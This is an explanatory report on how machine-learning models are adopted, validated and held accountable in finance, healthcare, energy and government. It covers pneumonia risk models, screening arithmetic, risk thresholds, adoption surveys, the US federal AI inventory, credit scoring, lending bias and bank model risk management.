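# Machine Learning in Finance, Healthcare, Energy and Government: Adoption, Reliability and Accountability

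## What happens when a learned model enters a regulated decision?

Banks, hospitals, energy companies and public agencies use machine learning to predict events and to make or guide decisions. A bank estimates whether a borrower will repay, a hospital estimates whether a patient will get worse overnight, and a grid operator estimates how much power a city will use tomorrow. In each case, a learned model turns a record into a number, and a person or another program acts on it. A learned model is a function that its makers fitted to data instead of writing out as rules.

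Most of these users work in regulated industries, where a public authority licenses firms, sets their duties, and can inspect and punish them. In US banking, one such authority is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks and sends examiners into them. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave those examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other everyday business. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as some US federal documents have done since an executive order of September 2026. The term implies no level of ability, and some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026).

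Even in regulated industries, rules about models may not be binding. In April 2026 three US bank regulators jointly issued guidance on model risk, meaning the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. But they can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe practice. Using AI also does not change a bank's legal obligations, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary of the examiners' framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Public agencies are slightly different. A tax office, for example, is not licensed, but statutes, courts and auditors constrain it, and the people it makes decisions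 about cannot choose another.

Lenders were scoring credit applicants statistically long before people considered it AI. In the 1990s, card companies began using neural networks, models made of many simple adjustable units, to detect fraudulent payments. Models that read medical images followed from the mid-2010s, and language models from 2023. The newer methods have not made the older ones obsolete. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, machine-learning models have not consistently outperformed well-specified statistical ones at medical prediction.

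### Data, label, training, test

A project on pneumonia shows the steps. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 patients. The data were 46 facts about each patient, such as age, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The label, meaning the outcome to predict, was whether the patient died, and 1,542 did.

The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of the patients. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit the known labels as closely as possible. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) describes an algorithm in this sense as a procedure run on data to create a model. Logistic regression, an old and simple method, has roughly one number per fact, so a doctor can see how much extra risk the model assigns to cancer or age. A neural network has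 far more numbers, and no single one means much to a reader.

The model was not trained on the other 4,352 patients. A flexible enough model can more or less memorise its training cases and score well on them without being accurate on new patients, so its score on held-out patients is a more reliable measure of its accuracy.

The label a model is trained to predict deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Death is easy to record, but "fraud" in a bank's data often means fraud that somebody noticed, and "default" is recorded only for people who got a loan. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, says "the target is half the story" and so advises them to ask how the developers defined the label.

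Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the population it was developed on. External validation uses people from a different place, period or setting, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. This matters because the data a model receives in use may differ from the data it was built on, which is called distribution shift. Once a model is running, the safeguard is monitoring, which means checking its inputs, outputs and results as they come in.

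### From a score to an action

Suppose a new pneumonia patient arrives and the model puts the risk of death at 4%. To act on that estimate, the hospital needs a threshold above which it admits patients. This patient would go home with antibiotics if the threshold were 5%, but would get a bed if it were 3%. If the hospital sends home someone who was in real danger, they may die there. If it admits someone who was fine, they fill a bed that another patient needs and risk catching something worse, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

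The same process can determine whether a machine keeps running. A model scores a turbine's vibration, and if the score crosses a threshold, the control room shuts the turbine down. A false alarm stops generation for some hours, but a missed fault may destroy the turbine.

A regulated decision may include human oversight, meaning that someone approves, can override or supervises the model's output. Bank examiners distinguish between a human in the loop, who reviews and approves each output before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who watches the system as it runs and has the authority and practical means to intervene. Agents, which are systems built on language models that act through software tools, can take many actions in a row.

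### Ten thousand patients

If a model screens 10,000 patients and 2% of them have a condition, the group contains 200 true cases and 9,800 people without it.

Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%, so it finds 160 of the 200 and misses 40. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it does not flag, is 90%, so it clears 8,820 people and raises a false alarm on the other 980.

| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
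|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alarm | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of 1,140 alarms, 160 are correct. The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is therefore 14%.

Many people find this result hard to believe at first, given that 80% and 90% both sound respectable. But there are 49 healthy people for every sick one, and a tenth of a very large group outnumbers four fifths of a small one. In symbols, with *p* for the share of people who have the condition:

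positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the condition uses the same model, and its sensitivity and specificity hold, the model raises 1,600 true alarms and 800 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are correct. A vendor could quote the same sensitivity and specificity to both clinics, even though their staff would see very different shares of false alarms.

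Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If a nurse spends two minutes at the bedside, about seven visits for each real case is probably worthwhile. If the alarm leads straight to surgery, or in another setting stops somebody's benefit payments, six false alarms for every correct one would be very hard to defend. The model is informative in either case, because an alarm raises a patient's chance of having the condition from 2% to 14%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.5%.

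Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is a poor guide here. This model gets 89.8% of calls right, while one that never raised an alarm would get 98% right but find nobody. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide, warns cardiologists about this problem in screening for rare conditions.

### The threshold is a choice about errors

A model's sensitivity and specificity change in opposite directions as the threshold changes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. In the paper's data, 41% of the women had cancer.

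| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

For every 1,000 such women, raising the threshold from 6% to 50% spares about 170 healthy women a false alarm but leads to about 90 more missed cancers. Somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is to judge whether that is a good trade, because statistics can't settle it.

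The risk threshold for treatment depends on the harm *C* of treating a person who did not need it and the benefit *B* of treating a person who did. At a predicted risk *r*, treatment is worthwhile if *r* × *B* is larger than (1 − *r*) × *C*, so the threshold is *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*). Wynants and colleagues measured harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, which they estimated at 5% for unnecessary surgery, 95% for a missed cancer and 15% for a cancer found and treated. The benefit of finding a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

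The 31% threshold minimises the total number of mistakes, which means counting a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. Hardly anyone believes that, but doctors disagree about the right threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report that when clinicians in different countries were asked about ADNEX, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%.

At a 50% threshold, shown in the bottom row of the table, ADNEX has almost the same sensitivity and specificity as the imaginary screening model used on the 10,000 patients. Yet 85% of ADNEX's alarms are correct, compared with 14% of the screening model's, almost entirely because the disease was more common among the people tested with ADNEX.

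Some hospitals choose the alert threshold openly. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at several thresholds, and lets them pick one they have the staff to handle. One option is a limit of two or three alerts per true case, compared with about seven for the screening model above.

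### Two measures that need no threshold

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ADNEX model reached 0.91 in an external validation on 894 women.

The second is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns each of 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 of them should turn out to have it.

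A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues show this by dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The women stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. But a woman whose risk was 90% now has a score of 0.9%, far below any sensible threshold, and a surgeon following the model would advise her against the operation she needs. So no AUC, however high, is enough by itself to make a model useful.

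### Accurate, but not safe

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute NIST is now revising, distinguishes accuracy, reliability and safety, which people often treat as the same thing. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. Reliability is performing as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions, so one month of accurate results does not show that a model is reliable. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

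Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. A safety case is a structured assurance argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for what happens.

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

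Then a simpler model in the same project, one that produced readable rules, showed that patients with asthma were, oddly, less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that care was effective enough to lower their death rate below that of other patients. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive.

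Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed this. Those patients had received the same kind of care, so a model that had picked up the asthma pattern would have scored better for it. The models estimated who would die given normal hospital care, but the hospitals wanted to know whom they could safely send home. The bank regulators say more generally in their guidance that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

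The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They knew ways to repair the neural network too, such as retraining it without the asthmatics, but they decided against using it because they had no way to find out what else it had learned, Caruana and colleagues write. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, leading the network to rate them as low-risk. The researchers therefore gave up some accuracy for more assurance about what the model had learned. A newer kind of model that doctors can read and edit has since reduced this tradeoff, at least on this problem. On the 14,199 patients, it scored 0.857, slightly ahead of logistic regression at 0.843 and of the less readable methods in the same comparison.

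Nobody had to answer for the neural network because it was never used on patients. If an asthmatic patient had died after being sent home on the basis of its score, the developer, the hospital or the doctor who signed the discharge could have been held responsible. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to settle who is responsible before they use a model. NIST adds that accountability requires transparency. In this case, the patient's family could not have challenged the score unless someone had told them about it.

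## How widely are learned models used in finance, healthcare, energy and government?

Many learned models are now in everyday use, but estimates of how widely they are used depend heavily on who is counting. In 2026, 86% of the UK financial firms that answered a survey by their regulators said they used AI, while in a government survey of businesses, the share in finance was 39%. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 but reported fewer than a third of them as in operation. Most US hospitals use prediction models of some kind. In energy, the US federal list covers government bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, so it leaves out most of the industry.

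Nearly all of these figures measure the use of "AI", a looser category than learned models. Both a bank that refuses loans because of a score and a broker whose staff draft emails with a chatbot count as users.

### Finance: 86% or 39%?

The higher figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Participation was voluntary, according to Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), written for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon. In total, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The 86% therefore represents roughly 169 firms.

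The same survey found 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution against comparing the years directly, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. A different mix of respondents can change the result considerably even if no firm changes its use of AI. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which had 118 respondents, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of the firms that run exchanges, payments and other market infrastructure. At those rates, a survey of just these two groups would find 76% using AI if half the respondents were insurers, and 86% if three quarters were.

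That is an extreme case, and a changing mix probably doesn't explain the whole 28-point rise since 2022. A survey with a better sample also shows fast growth. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 UK businesses between January and April. It found that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*).

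The 39% figure for finance comes from Dwelly, a lettings company that analysed that survey. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* gives the previous year's result for finance and real estate combined, at 21%, so there is no exact earlier figure for finance alone. Real estate stood at 45% in 2026. If the groupings match, the combined figure must now be between 39% and 45%, about double the previous year's.

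The regulators' number seems to be so much higher mostly because of firm size. Most businesses are small, so a representative sample consists mainly of small ones, and a mortgage broker with four staff counts for as much as a national bank. The UK government makes this point about the 2024 figures, noting that larger firms across the economy had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Voluntary participation may also widen the gap, since a firm with a large AI programme has more to report and perhaps more reason to fill in a long form.

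The 39% figure is the better estimate for a typical finance business, but 86% is probably closer to the chance that a given customer's bank uses AI, because large firms have most of the customers.

Other surveys give different figures. Finastra, a company that sells software to banks, says that 99% of UK financial firms use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'*. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives across all industries in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI.

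| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finastra, 2026 | UK financial firms, asked by a supplier | 99% |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 196 UK financial firms that volunteered | 86% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, all industries | 69% |
| UK government, 2026 | Finance businesses in a representative sample | 39% |

A firm can also count as using AI even if it uses it very little. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and their own use averaged an hour and a half a week. In the UK government's survey, only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

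### What financial firms use it for

A yes-or-no count doesn't distinguish a firm with one small experiment from a firm with dozens of models in use. In 2024 the Bank of England also asked firms how many uses they had. The median was nine overall, 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international banks. The most common purpose was improving internal processes, at 41% of respondents, followed by cybersecurity at 37% and fraud detection at 33%.

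Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance and 16% as high, judging by things like the number of customers affected and the possible damage to the firm's finances. High-importance uses were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, where a model's output is more likely to affect what a customer pays or gets.

By 2026, operations and IT had grown from about 22% of reported uses to about 31%. The kind of model changed more. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026, according to DIGIT. Two years earlier, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17%. The most common type then was gradient boosting, at 32%. This method adds together many small decision trees and works well on the tables of figures that banks keep about customers and payments.

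The newer models' share of uses could rise from 17% to 56% without firms retiring any older models. Suppose firms had 100 uses in 2024, 17 of which involved foundation models. If they kept the other 83 and added only generative systems, the newer models would make up 56% of uses once the total reached about 189 (83 ÷ 0.44). Firms in 2024 expected growth on roughly that scale, with the median rising from nine uses to 21 within three years. The calculation is only approximate, because "foundation model" and "generative AI" are not quite the same category.

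### The US government's list

US federal agencies have to publish their uses of AI, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget combines the lists. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 56 agencies that submitted lists, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 that documented uses. Five large agencies, led by the Department of Health and Human Services with 447, account for just over half of the entries.

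GovExec reported that the federal inventory of AI uses grew by 105% in 2025, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the growth at nearly 70%. The figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024. GovExec's starts from the first release of that year's inventory, which had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, as FedScoop reported at the time. FedScoop's starts from the total of 2,133 that OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had reached by late January 2025, after more entries came in. The later total is the better base because it is more complete.

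| Starting point | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Revised total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Revised total, leaving out NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

Even the 69% increase overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole increase, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its use of AI had changed much. NASA had begun listing research projects that it used to leave out. The Department of Energy's total has also risen and fallen over the years, at least once because of a clarification about which research counts. Without NASA, the list still grew by half. Some of that must be new use, but the totals alone don't show how much.

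The list has large gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. It also lets other agencies leave out national security uses and exempts most basic and applied research. Brookings adds that the list does not account for AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025.

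Agencies' lists of their AI uses can also be incomplete or wrong. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked the lists for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five of 20 agencies had given full information on every use. Two had listed things they later decided were not AI.

Some other governments, including those of the UK and the Netherlands, publish registers. The Dutch register includes some algorithms that follow rules written by people, so its total isn't comparable with the American one.

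### On the list, but not yet running

OMB tells agencies to list a use from the moment they start developing or buying it, and to keep listing it after they retire it. The site AI Analytics, in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, breaks down OMB's file by stage:

| Stage | Uses | Share of 3,611 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
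| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

Only 1,040 entries are known to be in regular operation. Adding the pilots gives 1,480, or 41%. ExecutiveGov reports more than 1,800 deployed or piloted, which would be half the list. Its count may include the 338 entries with no stage, which would bring the total to 1,818, but there is no good reason to assume that all 338 are running. The lower count also fits better with other analyses of the file. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or not yet deployed, and the table gives 59%.

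An entry also gives little indication of how many people use a tool. According to an OMB official, more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a big commercial chatbot in 2025. Such a chatbot can take up one line on a list, and so can a model that three scientists use to sort satellite images.

### Hospitals and energy companies

The best-known count of AI products in healthcare is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s public list of authorised medical devices that use AI. It has well over a thousand entries, most of them for reading medical images. The list records which products companies may sell, but doesn't measure how many hospitals use them.

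The FDA's device list also leaves out many of the models that hospitals use. Hospitals get many of their prediction models, such as those that warn when a patient on the ward is getting worse, with their patient-record software or build them themselves, and a large share of these never go through the FDA.

The federal inventory includes one very large hospital system, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs for former members of the armed forces. The VA listed 367 uses for 2025, and 166 of them support health and medical services, according to Brookings. They include a tool that summarises clinical records. The Department of Health and Human Services listed another 89 health uses, but much of its work is funding, research and regulation, so those uses are weaker evidence about patient care.

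The Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates power and runs a transmission grid, had 39 uses on OMB's list for 2024. The median for large UK banks that year was also 39, though the TVA and the banks may well have divided their work into "uses" quite differently. The Department of Energy listed 340 uses for 2025, but it is mainly a research and policy department with large national laboratories, so its total is a poor guide to use in power stations. Agencies filed 131 uses under "energy and environment", a heading broad enough to include work unrelated to power supply.

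None of these numbers can be used to calculate what share of oil companies, utilities or grid operators use learned models. The four sectors also can't be ranked from the counts, because the finance surveys count firms, the FDA counts products and OMB counts projects. A sector with a few models that affect millions of people would look small by all three measures.

### Advising and deciding

The number of models an organisation uses matters less to the people affected than what it lets those models do. A model that drafts a summary for a doctor and a model that blocks a card payment each count as one use. In the 2024 UK survey, firms said that 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous.

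The US government labels some uses "high-impact" and requires agencies to manage their risks to a minimum standard or stop using them. Agencies gave 445 uses this label for 2025, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The equivalent labels covered 351 uses in 2024, under President Biden. Although the number rose, the labelled share of all listed uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

Part of the reason may be that the test changed. The Biden administration's labels applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's label applies if AI is "the principal basis" for it. If a benefits officer sees a high fraud score, reads the file and stops the payments, the score clearly influenced the outcome. It is much harder to say whether the score was the principal basis, and the officer may believe that the file was.

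Brookings matched more than a thousand uses across the two years. Of those that had carried the old labels, 175 kept an equivalent one and 32 lost it. For over half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded uses include machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. An agent still decides what to do about each threat, but a threat that the model ranks low may wait longer for an agent's attention.

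Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category, for uses that OMB's rules presume are high-impact but the agency has decided are not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover both the benefits officer's fraud score and the FBI's triage.

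Agencies also give the public incomplete information about the uses they do label high-impact. More than 85% of those in operation in 2025 lacked some of the details that OMB requires about how the agency limits the risks, such as testing, monitoring or a way to appeal.

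## How do banks and lenders use learned models, and how do they check them?

A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend and how much interest to charge. Banks also use learned models to stop fraudulent payments and look for money laundering, both of which are much rarer than defaults.

### From an application to a decision

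*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes the US car-loan market, where a dealer sends a buyer's application to several lenders at once. Each lender gets the buyer's credit report, a record of past borrowing, and adds facts such as income, the size of the loan and the value of the car. An algorithm then approves the application, rejects it or passes it to a credit analyst. The analyst assesses the application independently, without a full view of the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation.

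*A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) finds that overdue credit lines, serious negative entries on the credit report, recent applications for credit, and debt relative to income are consistently the strongest predictors of default.

The developer also has to define default, including how long to wait for it. In Khoei's main sample of car loans, 1.2% defaulted within 12 months, 2.9% within 24 and 4.7% within 36. A 12-month label would therefore count about three quarters of the loans that defaulted within 36 months as good. Waiting longer captures more defaults, but the model then has to be trained on older loans.

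Logistic regression gives each fact about the applicant a fixed number of points, adds them up to a total *z*, and converts the total to a probability:

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a typical applicant has a *z* of −3, which means a 4.7% risk. If a recent missed payment adds 0.7 to *z*, the risk rises to 9.1%, and if heavy debts add another 0.4, it rises to 13.0%.

In this model, a missed payment adds 0.7 for everyone, whether they have large savings or none, unless the developer writes in an exception. Gradient boosting can find such exceptions in the data because it fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier trees. The resulting model may count a missed payment heavily against people without savings and hardly at all against others.

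The extra flexibility helps a little. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) compared boosted trees with logistic regression, using models built on the same US data. The boosted trees were up to 2% more accurate, and in simulations they raised approvals by up to 4% at thresholds that mainstream lenders would be likely to use. A 4% increase would still affect many people, because about 55 million US credit card accounts were opened at similar thresholds in 2023. The pandemic limited the study to 12 months of repayments.

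The lender then needs a threshold, the estimated chance of default above which it refuses a loan. Suppose it earns $800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on one that defaults. By the same formula as for the ovarian tumours, the threshold is 800 ÷ (800 + 6,000), or about 12%. The applicant with a missed payment gets the loan, and the one who also has heavy debts does not. Many lenders also charge riskier borrowers more, so an error in the estimate can affect people well below the threshold.

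### The applicants who never got a loan

Because lenders see repayment only on the loans they make, they may never learn how most of their applicants would have behaved. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejected applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2% if every rejected applicant had repaid, and 89% if every one had defaulted. Neither extreme is plausible, but the repayment records alone aren't enough to determine where the true rate lies between them.

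As with the asthmatic pneumonia patients, an earlier decision shaped the outcomes in the data. This also affects testing, because the held-out borrowers are people whom an earlier model or analyst considered safe, which makes them a poor sample of future applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a model's score on these borrowers will overstate how well it performs on all applicants.

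Lenders often try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the training data, but there are good reasons to doubt that this works well. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted borrowers defaulted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) revisits a 2013 analysis that applied reject inference to these records, and concludes that the data lack the information needed for the correction. Its author also worked on the 2013 analysis.

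The most direct solution is to lend to some applicants at random and see whether they repay. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that did this with very small loans. They found that reject inference could improve a model only modestly. Better estimates of how the model would perform on all applicants were more useful. Their results suggest that using these estimates to decide how many people to accept could raise profit by about 8%. But random lending is expensive because the lender makes loans it expects to lose money on.

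### Fraud and money laundering

When someone pays by card, the bank has to allow or block the payment while the customer waits. It often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, which may be weeks later. If it blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine.

Fraud is also rare, so even a model with high specificity can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It catches 800 frauds and raises 9,990 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms are correct. At the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of 99.92% for half of its alarms to be correct.

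A bank can tolerate many false alarms about card payments because it can check each one easily by texting the customer. Money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime) is harder to check because the signs are usually patterns across many payments and accounts, and asking the customer would warn them. An investigator therefore reads the file and decides whether to report the case to the authorities. At ten minutes each, the 10,790 alarms in the example would take about 225 investigators a full working day.

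Banks seldom learn whether the customers they reported were laundering money. A model trained on past reports therefore learns what investigators found suspicious, and it tends to miss the schemes they missed. Even if a bank shows that such a model agrees with its staff 95% of the time, it may still know very little about how much laundering the model catches.

Wrongly blocked payments may also affect some groups of customers more than others. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends that banks check fraud models for this, as they would credit models. The recommendation is reasonable, but it is based on findings about lending rather than measurements of fraud models.

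### Who gained and who lost

The best evidence that models can outperform people at lending comes from a randomised experiment on 140,000 car-loan applications, reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020). The lender assigned each application to either an algorithm or human underwriters, the staff who assess a loan's risk and set its terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. According to the published version of the paper, people did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

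A model that predicts better on average can still help some groups less than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the newer models.

A flexible model might widen the gaps between groups by inferring a borrower's race from other facts, or by finding real patterns in risk that a simpler model misses and that happen to favour some groups. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gaps mainly to the real patterns. If they are right, a lender can't close the gaps just by deleting inputs that stand in for race.

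Models can also be less accurate for some groups, for reasons that better algorithms can't fix. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested a widely used credit score on the credit records of 50 million Americans. Rejected mortgage applicants had no mortgage to repay, so they checked how these applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

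Neither training a separate model for each group nor using more advanced machine learning reduced the gap much. Differences in credit files, such as having few past loans or only a few years of history, explained about half of it. The effect also reinforces itself, because someone who can't get a loan can't build the record that would help them get one. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half.

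New kinds of data may help more than new algorithms in lending. *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) compared outcomes for the same applicant at several lenders. Younger business owners were more likely to get a loan from lenders that looked at recent cash flow in the business's bank account.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits 79,251 personal loans from 2019 by a US online lender that approves and prices loans with no human involvement. If a lender prices risk correctly, it should earn similar returns from each group, even if some groups default more often. This lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

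Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers paid too little and women paid too much. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers built a model from the same inputs. That model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women.

When the researchers added race and gender to the model, its predictions matched the observed default rates for every group. Its AUC barely changed, rising from 0.665 to 0.667, so a bank that checked only the AUC would have missed the original model's errors. However, US law bars lenders from using race or gender this way, and the corrected model would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points.

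The audit has limits. The lender doesn't record race or gender, so the researchers estimated both, partly from borrowers' names. Comparing returns also can't detect unfair refusals, because refused loans have no returns.

### When the economy changed

The randomised experiment took place in normal times. Khoei studied what happened after COVID-19 arrived, when a borrower's credit history suddenly became less useful for predicting whether they would keep their job.

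Nissan's and Volkswagen's lending arms were more likely to use automated decisions for borrowers just above certain credit scores than for those just below. Khoei used these jumps to compare similar borrowers, in a sample of 179,968 loans. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. After it began, automated loans did worse:

| Time since the loan | Default rate, whole sample | Estimated increase for automated loans relative to human ones |
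|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | 3.6 points |
| 24 months | 1.4% | 9.1 points |
| 36 months | 2.7% | 14.3 points |

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. An increase of 14.3 percentage points looks implausible in a sample where 2.7% of loans defaulted. Crossing one of the credit-score cutoffs raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 percentage points, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults, and any error in it, more than tenfold.

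Other evidence in the paper supports this conclusion. After the pandemic began, lenders that automated every decision did worse than lenders that used both automated and human underwriting. Human underwriters had responded to the crisis by approving smaller and shorter loans, while the automated systems' decisions changed little.

### How US banks check their models

US bank regulators call the work of preventing such failures model risk management. Their April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, covers "complex" quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This includes credit models, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules that don't use such theory. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents.

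Suppose a bank wants to use boosted trees to approve credit cards. It first adds the model to its inventory, a list of the models it uses or is developing. Then it judges how much could go wrong, based on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its complexity, assumptions and data quality. Materiality depends on what the bank uses the model for and how much business relies on it. A model that decides every card application is highly material and needs thorough checks, but the bank may only need to monitor the performance of a minor one.

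The bank then validates the model, usually before using it. Validators first check conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense for the purpose. They might ask why the label covers only 12 months when customers keep their cards for years, or how the developers dealt with rejected applicants.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 4% of a group would default and 6% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild the model. Monitoring continues this comparison as customers, products and markets change, and should have alerted car lenders in 2020. Neither outcomes analysis nor monitoring can reveal much about people the bank turned away.

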